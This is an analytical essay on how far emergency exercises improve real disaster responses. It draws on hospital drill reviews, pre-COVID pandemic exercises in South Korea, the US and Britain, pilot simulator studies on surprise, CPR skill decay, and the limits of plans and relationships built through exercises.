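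Ratwatte and colleagues were more optimistic, at least about low-cost exercises. UK hospitals could use an Emergo exercise to meet the government's requirement for a live one until 2016, when the rule became stricter. None of the 36 studies in the review shows that the stricter rule leads to a better response. The review also doesn't show that the two types are equally good, because the reviewers did not assess the quality of the studies and only six covered Emergo-type exercises.

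They also wrote that learning from Emergo carries over and made "a significant difference" in a real mass-casualty incident. They cite one study for this, evidently the Manchester survey, which two of the review's authors, Skryabina and Reedy, also wrote. It found no clear difference in how well the two groups of staff thought they had responded.

Some reviews judge effectiveness only by performance in the exercise itself. *Use of Simulation in Full-Scale Exercises for Response to Disasters*, a review of 20 studies, asked how effective simulation is "as assessed in full-scale exercises". Others draw stronger conclusions than this kind of research can support. Evidence Aid's *Simulation exercises for disaster preparedness* (2024) summarises a review that covered 29 articles and called such exercises an excellent tool for improving both planning and response. The summary does not mention that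 researchers have seldom measured real responses.

Publication bias may also make exercises look more effective than they are. Ledbury and colleagues considered it the greatest limitation of their review because they knew of large annual exercises that never appear in journals.

### What a weak correlation would mean

If a study of many hospitals found that the number of exercises barely predicted performance in real emergencies, the count would be a poor guide for regulators judging which hospitals are ready. Exercises could still be useful, because several things can hide a real benefit.

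One is a lack of variation. Where a rule makes every hospital exercise about equally often, the counts hardly differ and have little to predict with. If the correlation is *r* among hospitals that choose freely, and a rule shrinks the spread of their counts to a fraction *k* of what it was, the correlation becomes roughly

*rk* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*k*²)

A correlation of 0.5 would fall to about 0.19 if the spread in the number of exercises shrank to a third, even though each exercise did as much good as before. A researcher would need more than 200 hospitals to have a good chance of detecting the weaker correlation, compared with about 30 for the original.

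Performance scores can also bunch together. *Maintaining Preparedness to Severe Though Infrequent Threats* covers 23 hospitals that evaluators assessed at least five times in a decade on their preparedness for a chemical emergency. The hospitals averaged more than 95 for both equipment and staff knowledge. Repeated evaluation may have produced these high scores, which would be a success, but scores so close to the maximum leave little room for further exercises to show an effect.

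Counting exercises also gives very different events equal weight. *Hospital disaster planning in south-western Germany*, a survey of 214 clinics, found that 75% held emergency exercises, but fewer than a third of that group held full ones. Many of the others exercised only their command staff. A three-year count gives an exercise held last month the same weight as one held 35 months ago, even if half the participants in the older one have since left.

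The most serious omission in these studies is whether anyone fixed the faults that the exercises revealed. If half of all hospitals corrected the faults and gained five points in performance from each exercise, while the other half filed the report and gained nothing, the average gain would be 2.5 points per exercise. A regulator might conclude that exercises help only a little, when they help a lot in hospitals that act on the findings. Greater Manchester Police reportedly held more than 100 exercises in two years, so it would have looked excellent by number of exercises alone.

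Follow-up after exercises is often uneven. In *A national study of in-hospital preparedness for Mass Casualty Incidents and disasters*, 56% of the 97 respondents said that their hospital held a disaster exercise at least once a year, but only 42% reported a structured evaluation afterwards. Some others used a questionnaire or another method. Forty-two respondents said that an evaluation had followed an activation of their hospital's emergency plan, and 30 of these said that it had led to a revised plan. A researcher who recorded corrections as well as exercises could test directly which of the two predicts performance.

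Even a strong correlation between exercising and performance could reflect good management. Comparing the same hospitals over several years would help. If a hospital did better in the years after it had exercised and corrected its plan than in years when it had not, good management alone would be a less convincing explanation.

Such a study may be practical even though great disasters are rare. In *Evaluation of prehospital preparedness for major incidents on a national level*, a survey of Norwegian emergency services, 59 of 149 respondents (40%) said that their organisation had activated its major incident plan within the last two years. Most of these incidents were presumably far smaller than a bombing, but they were real, and emergency services routinely log when a call came in, when the first crew arrived and when the last patient left. A comparison also needs variation in how often services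 exercise, and in the national hospital survey, the share of respondents whose hospitals exercised at least yearly ranged from 38% to 80% between regions. A researcher could match records of exercises and corrections with the emergency services' logs to find out whether the services that exercised more, or corrected more, reached and moved their patients sooner.

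## Pandemic exercises before COVID-19

COVID-19 tested every country's pandemic preparations at once, with a new virus. Three governments had rehearsed a pandemic in the years just before it, Britain in October 2016, the United States in August 2019 and South Korea in December 2019. The South Korean exercise was by far the smallest, but it is the one officials credit with improving their response. The huge American and British exercises exposed serious faults, most of which had not been fixed when the virus arrived.

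### A family returns from China

On 17 December 2019, 22 managers, disease investigators and laboratory specialists held a tabletop exercise at the Korea Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (KCDC), the national public health agency. The agency published its own account, *2019 Tabletop Exercise for Laboratory Diagnosis and Analyses of Unknown Disease Outbreaks* (2020). In the scenario, a family of four visited a cave and a farmers' market on a tour of Yunnan and Hong Kong. They came home with coughs but no fever, so the airport's thermal cameras missed them. The father went to work, met ten colleagues and had dinner with three friends. By the fourth day he and the grandfather had died, and the hospital's tests had not found a cause.

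The participants talked through how they would identify the disease. In the script, staff first ruled out Ebola and similar viruses in a high-security laboratory, then tested for other known causes, and every result was negative. They then grew the virus in cells and read its genetic code, and on 29 December, 12 days after the samples arrived, they confirmed a new coronavirus. The script had them consult the World Health Organization (WHO) on 31 December, the same day that health officials in Wuhan announced a real outbreak of unexplained pneumonia.

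The participants identified a possible way to shorten the twelve days, a pan-coronavirus test. Laboratories usually detect a virus by PCR, which copies a chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to measure. Most PCR tests target a stretch found in only one virus, but a pan-coronavirus test targets one that coronaviruses share, so it can detect a coronavirus that nobody has seen before. Staff then read the copied fragment to identify the coronavirus.

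Lee Sang-won, who helped lead the exercise, called its match with real events "blind luck" in a Reuters report published by RNZ, *South Korean emergency exercise led to faster Covid-19 response* (2020). The luck was mainly in the timing, since the organisers had chosen a coronavirus from China because of SARS, which emerged there in 2002, and Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), which caused a bad outbreak in South Korea in 2015.

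### From the tabletop to the first case

On 3 January 2020, the laboratory task force of the Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency (as it has been called since September 2020) decided to test possible cases of the Wuhan pneumonia in South Korea. *Early Laboratory Preparedness of the Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency*, by Kim, Kang and colleagues, reports that the task force already had a list of 31 known pathogens to rule out. The task force added a pan-coronavirus test, partly because of the tabletop exercise and partly because reports from China were beginning to point to a coronavirus.

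The first suspected patient, on 7 January, was negative on every test. On 19 January a woman from Wuhan arrived at Incheon airport with a fever. She tested negative for eight common respiratory viruses but positive on the pan-coronavirus test, and the genetic fragments it copied matched the new virus exactly. She became the country's first confirmed case the next day. By 24 January all 18 regional public laboratories were using the test, after proving their accuracy on samples the agency sent them. By the end of the month they also had a test specific to the new virus, which the agency had adapted from a method on the WHO's website.

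This is a well-documented link between an exercise and a real response. Staff recognised in December that they needed a pan-coronavirus test, had one 17 days later and used it on a real patient. But the exercise probably sped up the response by only a matter of days. Chinese scientists released the virus's genome on 12 January and the WHO shared a test specific to the virus on 13 January, so a laboratory that had never considered a pan-coronavirus test could have adopted the specific one soon afterwards. The exercise had also reminded staff of an existing tool, since the agency based its test on methods published in 2008 and 2013.

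The Reuters report gives the exercise more credit, saying that the experts developed the procedure for finding the pathogen in response to the scenario and that the exercise played a key role in slowing the epidemic. But Kim and colleagues date the procedure to 2018, when the agency set up the task force. The tabletop added a chance for investigators and laboratory staff to work through the procedure together, each with a card listing their tasks. That may have made January's work smoother, but nobody measured the effect, and the people who credit the exercise had helped to run it.

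The Japan Times (2022) calls the tabletop a quarterly exercise, but the agency describes it as the first national training of its kind. If the agency is right, the case involves a single timely exercise and provides little evidence about repeated exercising.

### What MERS had already changed

The 2015 MERS outbreak infected 186 people in South Korea and exposed a shortage of testing capacity. At first KCDC did all the tests itself. Forty hospitals began testing on 6 June, when new cases were already falling. They had no approved test kits, so they had to use products sold for research, after officials had determined which were reliable.

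The government then created an emergency procedure for approving test kits and a standing group of public and private laboratory experts. A change in the law also let investigators trace infected people through phone locations, card payments and security cameras, and KCDC gained more investigators. Officials first used the emergency approval procedure in 2016, for Zika virus. It took about 60 days to get private laboratories testing that year and ten days in 2020.

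On 27 January, a week after the first case, officials met more than 20 medical companies at Seoul's main railway station. *Ten decisive scenes in the COVID-19 epidemic of South Korea* (Hwang, 2020) lists the December exercise first and this meeting third. The meeting probably mattered more than the exercise, because the companies could mass-produce test kits. Regulators approved the first kit on 4 February, and 47 medical institutions began testing on 7 February. By 9 March the country could run about 20,000 tests a day, according to Kim and colleagues.

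The dates allow a rough comparison between the tabletop exercise and the reforms made after MERS. The crisis came on 18 February, when a case linked to a church in Daegu led officials to test about 9,000 of its members. If everything had happened a week later without the tabletop, private testing would have started on 14 February, still in time for Daegu. If approval had taken 60 days without the reforms, as it had for Zika, private testing would have started in late March, after the worst of the first wave. On these assumptions, the reforms explain most of South Korea's advantage in testing.

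### Crimson Contagion

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) held a much larger exercise four months before the South Korean one. Crimson Contagion, a functional exercise, ran from 13 to 16 August 2019. According to HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), the exercise involved 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 74 local health departments and regional coalitions, and 87 hospitals. In the scenario, tourists caught a new strain of bird flu in China and carried it around the world, and the first American case appeared in Chicago. Forecasters expected 110 million Americans to fall ill and 586,000 to die.

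The exercise exposed faults that became familiar the following spring:

| What participants found in August 2019 | What happened in 2020 |
|---|---|
| HHS was meant to lead but couldn't direct or pay other departments, and many were unsure whether it or FEMA was in charge | The lead passed from the health secretary to the vice-president in February, and FEMA took over coordination in March |
| Emergency money from Congress could take two months or more | The White House asked on 24 February and had the money on 6 March, but the first case had been in January |
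| The country made too few masks, syringes and other supplies, and other countries would keep their own | Hospitals ran short of protective equipment, and officials feared running out of ventilators |
| Nobody was sure which disaster and industrial production laws applied to a pandemic | The president invoked both sets of laws in March |
| States did not know how to request supplies, and many requests went unanswered | States bid against each other and the federal government for equipment |

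The legal doubts and the funding were easier to resolve than participants had feared, once the president and Congress wanted to act. The supply shortage was much harder to resolve because building a mask factory takes more than two weeks.

HHS fixed almost none of this in time. The covering letter on its report is dated 9 December 2019, and the cover is dated January 2020. Stars and Stripes (2021) reported that officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that they had no time to act on the recommendations before the pandemic accelerated. That is a reasonable excuse for the empty warehouses, but a weaker one for the confusion over who was in charge, because that problem was already known. Senior officials had agreed in an earlier exercise that HHS would lead, but departments were still interpreting this differently in the run-up to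 August.

Crimson Contagion also left out the early stage of an outbreak, when the first failures in the COVID-19 response occurred. The exercise began 47 days after the first American case in its scenario, when scientists had already identified the virus and antiviral drugs worked against it. Participants therefore didn't have to develop a test, screen travellers or bring citizens home. In early 2020 the first test kits from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) were faulty, and private laboratories waited until the end of February for permission to use their own tests. GAO found that HHS was also unprepared to bring Americans home from abroad because it had never practised this in an exercise.

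HHS had included diagnostics among the goods that would be scarce, although a Senate committee paper quoted by the trade association ANCOR listed shortages of testing supplies as a previously unidentified gap. But participants had discussed tests only as something to buy, and nobody had practised what to do if the country had no working test.

In the United States, CDC held 15 exercises and HHS held 11 between 2010 and 2019, according to an opinion article in The Hill that cites a Senate report. GAO had recommended joint exercises between HHS and the Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent department, as early as 2007, according to the Sun Journal. GAO's *After-Action Findings and COVID-19 Response Revealed Opportunities to Strengthen Preparedness* (2021) compared reports on earlier exercises and real incidents with the response to COVID-19. It found that agencies did not routinely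 work together to look for patterns and root causes in the results. They could therefore mistake a recurring fault for a new one.

The pattern continued after COVID-19. The government already had an effective vaccine when the 2022 mpox outbreak began, but HHS took three months to order the right number of doses, according to CIDRAP's *GAO report*. By January 2026 the department had written procedures for a single after-action programme, but GAO had not yet seen the department use them.

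### Cygnus and Alice

Britain had more time to correct the faults its exercise found. Exercise Cygnus ran for three days in October 2016 and involved about 950 people from central government, the health service, prisons and local planning groups. The exercise began in the seventh week of an imagined flu pandemic that could infect half the population and kill between 200,000 and 400,000 people. Public Health England concluded that the country's plans and capacity were insufficient for a severe pandemic. One worry was that hospitals would need to move patients into a care sector without the staff or beds to take them. The organisers recorded 22 detailed lessons, but the government did not publish the report until October 2020, months after a newspaper obtained a leaked copy.

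Officials acted on some of the exercise's 22 lessons. They drafted emergency legislation that became the basis for the Coronavirus Act of March 2020. But the government then moved staff from pandemic planning to preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. Evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry indicated that officials had completed only eight of the lessons when the pandemic began. Social care also remained weak. In about a month in the spring of 2020, English hospitals discharged roughly 25,000 patients to care homes, many of them untested. Researchers disagree about how many outbreaks this caused, but the care homes were clearly unready.

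British health officials rehearsed both flu and a coronavirus before COVID-19. A common defence is that Cygnus, the flu exercise, rehearsed the wrong disease. British flu plans assumed that nobody could stop a pandemic virus from spreading, so participants did not practise mass testing or quarantine. The inquiry agreed in its first report, in 2024, that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. But in February 2016 officials had also held Exercise Alice, a tabletop exercise on a MERS outbreak in Britain. Participants asked for work on protective equipment, a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation, and a briefing on what had happened in South Korea.

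Alice took place nearly four years before the pandemic, and its scenario was about as close to COVID-19 as South Korea's, but its lessons had much less effect. This is most likely because South Korea had recently had a MERS outbreak, in which 38 people died and the public blamed KCDC. Lee told Reuters that his team's motto was "never again". British officials had seen only a handful of imported MERS cases.

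### Preparedness scores and deaths

In October 2019, two American organizations, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, published the Global Health Security Index with the Economist Intelligence Unit. It scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to handle epidemics. The United States came first with 83.5, Britain second with 77.9 and South Korea ninth with 70.2. By the end of 2020, the United States and Britain had each officially recorded over 1,000 COVID-19 deaths per million people, while South Korea had recorded about 18.

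Three countries could be exceptions, but studies of many more found little sign that the scores predicted success. In 2020, Haider and colleagues compared the index and a separate WHO evaluation with how quickly countries detected the virus and how many people died, and found no useful correlation. In a larger analysis of 177 countries, published in *The Lancet* in 2022, Bollyky and colleagues found that preparedness scores did not meaningfully predict infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Countries where people trusted the government and each other had fewer infections.

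Some studies of reported deaths found more deaths in better-prepared countries. Differences in reporting alone can produce this result, because countries with good laboratories and registries score well on preparedness and also count more of their dead. For example, if country A loses 100 people per 100,000 and records 90% of the deaths, while country B loses 200 and records 30%, A reports 90 deaths per 100,000 and B reports 60. A then looks worse, although its true death rate is half as high.

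In 2023 Ledesma and colleagues tried to remove this bias by using excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal year. They also adjusted for age, because COVID-19 was far deadlier for old people and rich countries have older populations. They found that countries with higher scores had lower mortality. Some of these researchers had helped develop the index, so they had an interest in defending it, but both corrections are sensible.

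The *Lancet* researchers had also allowed for under-reporting and age, but they found no benefit, so the answer depends on which other factors researchers adjust for. Wealth is the hardest to adjust for. Rich countries score higher, and they also bought vaccines earlier, which would have lowered their deaths in 2021 however much they had rehearsed. But wealth also pays for laboratories and planners, so a researcher who removes its whole effect may remove some of the benefit of preparedness too. Many poorer countries don't register most deaths, so modellers have to estimate their excess deaths, partly from characteristics such as income that are also related to the scores.

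These studies are not a good test of exercises because they mainly tested the index's overall scores, and exercising response plans is only one of its 34 indicators. That indicator gives credit for holding a recent exercise and listing the gaps it revealed, but doesn't show whether anyone closed them. A count of hospital exercises has the same limitation.

### Rehearsing the wrong disease

The new disease was close to what the organisers of South Korea's exercise expected, although the exercise is often presented as preparation for the unknown. Diagnosis by exclusion, the part of the procedure that would work for any disease, could only show what the airport patient did not have. The test that detected the virus depended on a correct guess about its family. If the virus had belonged to another family, the laboratory would have had to grow and sequence it, which took 12 days in the exercise's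 script, or wait for Chinese scientists to publish the genome. The case supports preparing for a whole class of threats that experts think likely, but it is weak evidence about whether exercises help with threats outside that class. Experiments on surprise address that question more directly.

Crimson Contagion and Cygnus are better evidence about unfamiliar threats, because both simulated flu and the real virus was a coronavirus. The faults they exposed in organisations and supplies carried over to COVID-19 almost unchanged, since confusion over who is in charge, a shortage of masks or a lack of staff in care homes doesn't depend on which virus is spreading. The assumptions tied to flu, such as a stockpile of drugs that worked, carried over badly, as did the decision to begin the scenarios weeks into the outbreak. Organisers preparing for something new could start a scenario earlier, before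 anyone knows what the threat is, as the South Koreans did.

South Korea, the United States and Britain differed more in how much they had to change than in what they learned. KCDC's laboratory staff could add a test on their own authority. Fixing the American problems required money from Congress, new factories and agreement between departments that each had reason to think they were in charge. Britain had more than three years to act, but its lessons were spread across many bodies and, as with the police in Manchester, nobody made sure that the corrections were made.

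## Familiarity, relationships and tested plans compared

The clearest benefit of South Korea's tabletop exercise was a change to a laboratory procedure, so it is a case of a tested plan. Southmead's maternity drills helped by making staff familiar with a few movements. The table sorts the main cases by how the exercises helped. "Shown" means that a document, a count or a record of what people did connects the exercises with a better response. "Claimed" means that participants, organisers or reviewers credit the mechanism, or that it is plausible, without such evidence. "Absent" means that nothing suggests the exercises helped in this way, and in one row they made things worse.

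| Case | Familiarity | Relationships | Tested plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 | Claimed | Claimed | Claimed |
| Manchester Arena, hospitals, 2017 | Claimed | Absent | Shown |
| Manchester Arena, services at the scene, 2017 | Claimed | Absent | Absent |
| World Trade Center evacuation, 2001 | Claimed | Absent | Absent |
| Kamaishi schools, 2011 | Shown | Claimed | Absent |
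| Unosumai disaster prevention centre, 2011 | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Southmead maternity drills, from 2000 | Shown | Claimed | Absent |
| South Korea's coronavirus tabletop, 2019 | Claimed | Claimed | Shown |
| Crimson Contagion, United States, 2019 | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Exercise Cygnus, Britain, 2016 | Absent | Absent | Shown |

Some of these marks are generous. The Kamaishi pupils ran a practised route without waiting for instructions, so the drills clearly shaped their escape, but schools in nearby towns lost almost as few children. Cygnus is marked only for the draft legislation that ministers used in 2020. Okawa Elementary School is left out because there is no good record of any tsunami drill there.

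No case has good evidence for relationships, partly because organisations don't record where two officers first met. The marks show how strong the evidence is, and a mechanism could matter a great deal without leaving any evidence.

### Pilots who expected the emergency and pilots who didn't

Airline pilots are a good group in which to study familiarity because they rehearse emergencies in simulators throughout their careers, and researchers can give them the same emergencies again under controlled conditions. Steve Casner, a psychologist at NASA, and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, did this with 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a study published in 2013. According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a news release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, all 18 responded correctly when an emergency unfolded as it did in training. When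 the researchers presented the same emergencies in unfamiliar ways, the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors.

Geven thought that training had left out the skill of recognising an emergency in its various forms. A pilot in a predictable session knows an engine is about to fail and only has to carry out the response, whereas in a real flight the pilot first has to work out what is wrong.

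The experiment changed both what the pilots expected and how the emergency looked, so it can't show which of the two caused the errors. The researchers also did not report checking whether the pilots were surprised. *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) addressed both problems by keeping the emergency the same and changing only the pilots' expectations. The emergency was an aerodynamic stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. To recover, the pilot has to push the nose down, which can feel wrong in an aircraft that is already falling.

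Twenty airline pilots, averaging about 7,000 flying hours, learned a standard recovery procedure and practised it in a simulator. Each then met the same stall twice, in an order that varied between pilots. They knew that one stall would come as they crossed a landmark. Before the other, the researchers told them that the session had moved on to illusions of motion. Just as that stall began, the researchers asked the pilot to rate his motion sickness on a scale next to the throttle.

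The researchers checked four parts of the stall recovery, such as pushing the nose down before doing anything else. For each part, the share of pilots who did it properly was between 25 and 50 percentage points lower when the stall was a surprise. Fourteen of the 20 got fewer parts right than when they expected the stall, and none got more. On average, pilots got 1.35 fewer parts right when surprised. One pilot said afterwards that he "had to think for a moment and regain control".

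All the pilots still recovered without losing a dramatic amount of height, so they could still use their training. They had practised the procedure only briefly, and Landman and colleagues could not rule out that fully proficient pilots would resist the effects of surprise. The pilots also looked away from the instruments to see the sickness scale, so distraction may explain part of the effect.

An American experiment with an unexpected stall produced a similar result. *Evaluation of Stall Models for Training* reports that fewer than a quarter of the airline pilots strictly followed the recovery procedure from their briefing, and fewer than half kept the nose down until the stall warning stopped. The Flight Safety Foundation describes what appears to be the same experiment and gives the number of airline pilots as 40. The researchers did not test the same pilots with an expected stall, so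 some of these errors may have had nothing to do with surprise.

### Varied practice

In 2018 Dutch researchers published a test of whether less predictable training would help. They divided another 20 airline pilots into two groups of ten, mostly at random, but moved three pilots to balance experience. Both groups flew 14 practice runs, about half an hour in total, in a simulated twin-propeller light aircraft that was largely new to them. They practised with one failed engine, which pulls the aircraft to one side, and with a failed rudder, which makes that pull harder to correct.

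One group of pilots knew which fault was coming and practised nearly identical runs. The instructor told the other group only that something would go wrong, then mixed the faults and changed their timing and the wind. The second group took longer to identify the faults during practice, so an observer might have concluded that they were learning less.

The main test combined the two faults in a flight from an unfamiliar airfield. One engine lost 60% of its power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. Neither group had practised landing in that condition. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four others in the predictable group lost control in the air. If the type of practice made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance only about once in 180 experiments.

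The pilots' use of the throttle helps explain the result. At low speed, power from the good engine pushes the aircraft to one side more strongly than the controls can correct. Three pilots in the predictable group responded to the loss of control by adding power, which made it worse. Pilots with varied practice used an average of 19% of maximum power at the critical speed, compared with 56% in the predictable group. They seem to have learned the principle behind the practice runs as well as the steps.

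The researchers also tested both groups on a false airspeed reading, a fault unrelated to anything they had practised. The varied group took an average of 118 seconds to identify it and the predictable group took 136, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Varied practice helped pilots apply a principle in a new situation, but gave them no clear advantage with a different kind of fault. With ten pilots in each group, the test could have missed a small advantage. The researchers ran both tests straight after the practice, so it is unknown whether the benefit would have lasted a month.

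*Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity* (Peng, Niu and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulator study in which 27 trainee pilots faced two unexpected events in an aircraft they knew well. Their flying errors were about 14% larger after a stall than after a minor instrument failure. The difference was much larger among 25 trainees in a less familiar twin-engine aircraft. The researchers concluded that familiarity reduces the effect of an urgent surprise. That is plausible, but the urgent event in the second aircraft was an engine failure instead of a stall, which may also explain some of the difference. The researchers note that an earlier study found no significant difference in performance between expected and unexpected events.

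These experiments help explain why familiarity worked so well at Southmead. Shoulder dystocia looks much the same each time, so staff who have practised the manoeuvres have little to work out first. A terrorist attack or a building fire is easier to misread. Some of the staff in San Bernardino thought the shooting was a drill, and some people in the World Trade Center waited in a hallway for instructions because that was how drills began.

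Most disaster exercises resemble the predictable practice, because staff know the date and type of incident in advance and a facilitator announces what has happened. Unannounced exercises like those with the actors in New York require staff to recognise the problem themselves, but sending the same patient with the same story every year would lose some of that benefit. Large exercises could be varied by changing the place, the hour and the missing piece of equipment, even if the plan stays the same. This is a reasonable idea given the pilot studies, but they tested individuals at the controls, and a hospital or police force may not respond in the same way.

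### How quickly practised skills fade

The best measurements of forgetting come from cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), the chest compressions and rescue breaths given to someone whose heart has stopped. *Impact of structured basic life-support course on nurses' cardiopulmonary resuscitation knowledge* followed 57 nurses in a children's department. Before the course, none could perform good CPR alone. Immediately afterwards 63% could, but six months later only 16%.

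If that decline was steady, the share of competent nurses halved about every three months. It would be about 4% after a year without practice, so a nurse who trained once a year would spend most of the year below the standard. The same nurses kept other skills better. Over the six months, the share who gave effective compressions with a partner fell from 86% to 63%, while the share who could deliver breaths with a bag and mask rose from 93% to 97%. The average knowledge test score fell only from 83% to 76%. Written tests after an exercise may therefore be a poor guide to how long people will be able to do what they learned.

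Members of the public seem to forget too. In *Three-Month Retention of Basic Life Support with an Automated External Defibrillator*, only about 11% passed a practical test three months after training, although on average they still performed 13 or 14 of the 17 skills adequately. In *Comparison of Long-Term Effects between Chest Compression-Only CPR Training and Conventional CPR*, police officers' technique had also declined after three months. Officers who had learned only chest compressions kept their skills better than those who had also learned rescue breaths, which supports giving people less to remember.

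Children may hold on to their skills for longer. *Skill retention after school-based CPR training*, a meta-analysis of 18 studies, found that pupils kept their skills for at least two to four months. Their skills then seemed to decline, particularly in calling an ambulance and placing their hands correctly, but the decline was not statistically significant.

Frequent short practice slows the loss of CPR skills. *What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies*, a review of retraining in children's resuscitation, describes a Canadian trial with 87 hospital staff. One group was to practise at least once a month with live feedback, and 85% of them did. Twelve months later, this group had kept its gains and was more likely to perform excellent CPR than staff who had taken a conventional course. Lee (2026), in *Training interval, feedback, and retention in cardiopulmonary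 resuscitation education*, reviewed 20 studies and also concluded that training spread over time generally preserves skills better than a single session. Only three of those studies had a low risk of bias, and the evidence comes mainly from mannequins rather than patients.

Some skills fade faster than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), another study by Casner's group, found that pilots who relied on automation kept their control of the aircraft reasonably well. They seemed to keep the thinking skills needed to fly by hand better the more actively they had supervised the automation. Comparable skills in a disaster would include deciding which patient goes first or when to abandon a refuge, and an annual exercise gives a commander very little practice at such decisions.

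Southmead seems to contradict this, because its injury rate stayed low for a decade with training only once a year. One reason may be that its staff also treated real cases, about 140 a year by 2009 to 2012. Another may be that a team can perform well even if several members have forgotten something. Suppose each of four people in a delivery room has a 40% chance of remembering the right manoeuvre. If their memories are independent, the chance that at least one of them remembers is 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%, compared with 40% for a nurse alone with a patient. The rest of the team can follow whoever remembers, as untrained staff in Manchester reportedly followed colleagues who had attended Exercise Socrates.

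Staff turnover reduces familiarity even if nobody forgets anything. English hospitals must hold a live exercise only every three years. If a fifth of a hospital's staff leave each year, about half of those who took part in one exercise will have left by the time the next is due. Many of the staff will have missed the exercise altogether. At Okawa, most of the staff were new to the school, so it would have needed to drill every year to reach them.

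Practice can also make the wrong response a habit. *Training to improve emergency management decision-making*, a review of 95 papers, warns that practice "may merely make the imperfect permanent". The worst example is the residents who walked to the Unosumai centre, just as they had rehearsed eight days before.

### What builds relationships

Relationships are much harder to measure than physical skills such as chest compressions. The ideal study would map who knew whom in a city's emergency services before and after an exercise, and then during a real disaster. It would also need a similar city that held no exercise, because people make new contacts without exercises too. None of the cases in the table has such a record, so claims about relationships rest mainly on what commanders remember.

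Research on the networks that form during disasters shows that commanders' memories give an incomplete picture of who coordinated the response. The sociologists Carter Butts and Miruna Petrescu-Prahova mapped radio traffic among responders to the World Trade Center attacks and found that many of the people who connected others had no formal coordinating role. An exercise that only introduces official commanders to each other would leave these people out. Radio traffic shows who talked to whom but not whether they had met before, so it can't be used to measure how much earlier contact helped.

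Direct evidence on joint exercises is discouraging. *Training to improve emergency management decision-making* reports that the Swedish researchers Berlin and Carlström evaluated 19 joint field exercises by police, ambulance and fire services. They found only limited evidence that the exercises improved collaboration, and many interviewees said they had learned little. Services can train at the same site while each practises its own job. Firefighters made a similar complaint about Exercise Winchester Accord.

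Berlin and Carlström then designed a different kind of exercise, which concentrates on how the services start working together. The organisers stop the exercise once the services have formed a joint organisation and everyone has begun work. Participants discuss what they did on arrival and what they could have done differently, and see how long each step took. They then repeat the same scenario, which most exercises do not allow, and compare the times. Of the 178 participants in seven such exercises, 147 returned ratings, which were positive overall for collaboration, learning and usefulness.

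These ratings show that participants liked the design, but not that it built ties that would last until a real emergency. Even an improvement in the times would be hard to interpret, because a team that repeats the same scenario after discussing it should be faster anyway. Testing some of the same people on a new scenario several months later would be more informative.

Services that often work together probably build more ties through that work than through exercises. A fire officer who worked beside ambulance crews for half an hour at one road accident a week would spend 26 hours a year with them, while an annual one-day exercise might provide seven or eight, including the waiting. The officer would also meet many different crews over time, because accidents involve whichever crews are on duty. Boston's commanders had likewise come to know each other partly by managing the marathon and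 other public events.

Exercises are more useful where everyday work doesn't bring people together. A hospital manager may never meet a police firearms commander, and a public health laboratory may rarely deal with the manufacturers it would need in an epidemic. An exercise may be their only chance to meet before an emergency, although holding regular meetings would be cheaper. The 2020 meeting at Seoul railway station shows that people can also start working together after an emergency begins, if an official with enough authority calls them in.

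Shift work also limits the value of relationships formed in exercises, because they help only if both people are on duty or can be reached. Suppose an exercise brings together a fifth of the police force's duty commanders and a fifth of the fire service's. On any given night, the chance that both commanders on duty attended is 4%. If half of each group attends, it rises to 25%. Many calls between services will therefore be between strangers. A shared radio channel or an automatic instruction to send a fire commander is useful because it works whether or not the people involved have met.

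Turnover also erodes relationships faster than individual skills, because a tie is lost when either person leaves. If each person has an 80% chance of staying in post for another year, 64% of ties survive one year and 26% survive three, while 51% of individuals are still in post after three years. The loss is smaller when people move to another useful job and keep their contacts, but an organisation that relies on personal relationships still has to keep renewing them.

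Good relationships don't guarantee good decisions either. At both Okawa and Unosumai, people relied on neighbours who were wrong about the tsunami.

### Plans that work and plans that reassure

A plan can help by settling difficult questions before the emergency. *Training to improve emergency management decision-making* describes decision inertia, in which commanders keep weighing bad options and act too late or not at all. It is most likely when they have no procedure to follow and have seen too few similar events to rely on experience. Greater Manchester's distribution plan removed one such decision, the choice of hospitals.

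The review found very little evidence on whether exercises improve the decisions that remain. It found no evaluations of workshops or short decision games in emergency management, and the studies of drills and control-room exercises relied on participants' self-reports and did not measure decision-making. The evidence was better for debriefs, the discussions that teams hold after an event. Well-run debriefs can improve a team's later performance considerably. Most of this evidence comes from other kinds of work, but it supports the idea that what happens after an exercise matters as much as the exercise.

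In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the American sociologist Lee Clarke used the term "fantasy documents" for plans that were never likely to work. He studied plans for cleaning up a huge oil spill, evacuating Long Island after a nuclear accident and protecting civilians in a nuclear war. The organisations responsible had little or no experience of such events, so they often treated these disasters as larger versions of ones they understood, such as a small spill or an ordinary evacuation. The plans helped persuade regulators and the public that the danger was under control.

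Clarke thought many of the planners believed in their plans, so they were not necessarily lying. The oil industry had a detailed plan for a major spill in Alaska's Prince William Sound, but when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground there in 1989, crews recovered only a small fraction of the oil. The plan described equipment that was not available on the day and response times that crews could not meet.

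An exercise should be a good way to expose such a plan, but it can also make the plan look more credible. Success is evidence for a plan only if the plan could have failed in the exercise. If the scenario assumes that the roads are open, the drugs work or the refuge stays dry, participants can carry out the plan without testing those assumptions. Residents in Kamaishi completed a tsunami drill at the Unosumai centre, but the drill could not test whether the building would flood. Crimson Contagion similarly gave participants a virus that existing antiviral drugs could treat.

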